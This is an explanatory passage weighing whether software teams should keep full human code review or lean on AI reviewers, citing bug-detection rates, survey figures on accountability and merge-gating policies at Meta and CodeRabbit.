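People who want to end line-by-line human review argue that a company that keeps it without hiring the 11 readers it requires will get skimming and approvals without comment. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026), who founded a merge-tool company, argues that a team afraid to merge trivial changes automatically has a problem with its tests. AI reviewers also caught 64 per cent of the public bugs that had escaped human review, and they have improved quickly, while human reading speed has not.

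Those who want to keep human code review can point to the bugs that AI reviewers still miss, especially in private code. People were better than agents at finding code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. Danjou, who favours reading less code, agrees that a person must decide whether a change should exist at all.

The other main argument is about whether developers still understand the program. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and forum threads in which developers discussed review. Many developers feared that shallow reviews would leave nobody with a clear picture of the program, making later reviews shallower still. They also feared losing the training and shared responsibility that review had provided. The researchers present these as hypotheses drawn from what practitioners say, not as measurements of harm.

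People can also review code with an AI reviewer's help, but the evidence for this is mixed. Yang and colleagues estimate that a person and an agent together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs in their benchmark, assuming the person still finds everything that human reviewers originally found. They also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues. The experts found no additional serious issues and saved no time.

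The case for no longer reading every line is stronger when the aim is to find bugs, since people would struggle to match a $3 search at that price. The reason to keep some reading is to help people understand the code, a benefit researchers have hardly measured. A company could read the riskiest tenth of changes, a random tenth of the rest, and 5,000 lines of critical code twice, which would take about 97 hours a month, or just over three people. Nobody has tested whether a team that did this could repair the code it had not read. Yang and colleagues would allow only small, low-stakes changes to be merged without human review.

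Someone also has to be accountable when the code fails. If one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a system merges it, 48 per cent of respondents to the LeadDev survey would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14 per cent the person who approved it. These figures reflect opinion, not legal liability. The requester may be a product manager who could not have spotted the flaw, and in that case holding them accountable assigns blame but does not make the flaw less likely.

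At Meta, a person's change can skip normal review only if its author belongs to a group that takes turns responding when the software fails. For automated changes, Meta's RADAR blocks automatic merging for any type of task that has caused an incident in the past 60 days. At CodeRabbit, Gill said, engineers who merge risky changes without asking for a review must have their work reviewed by a person until their record improves.
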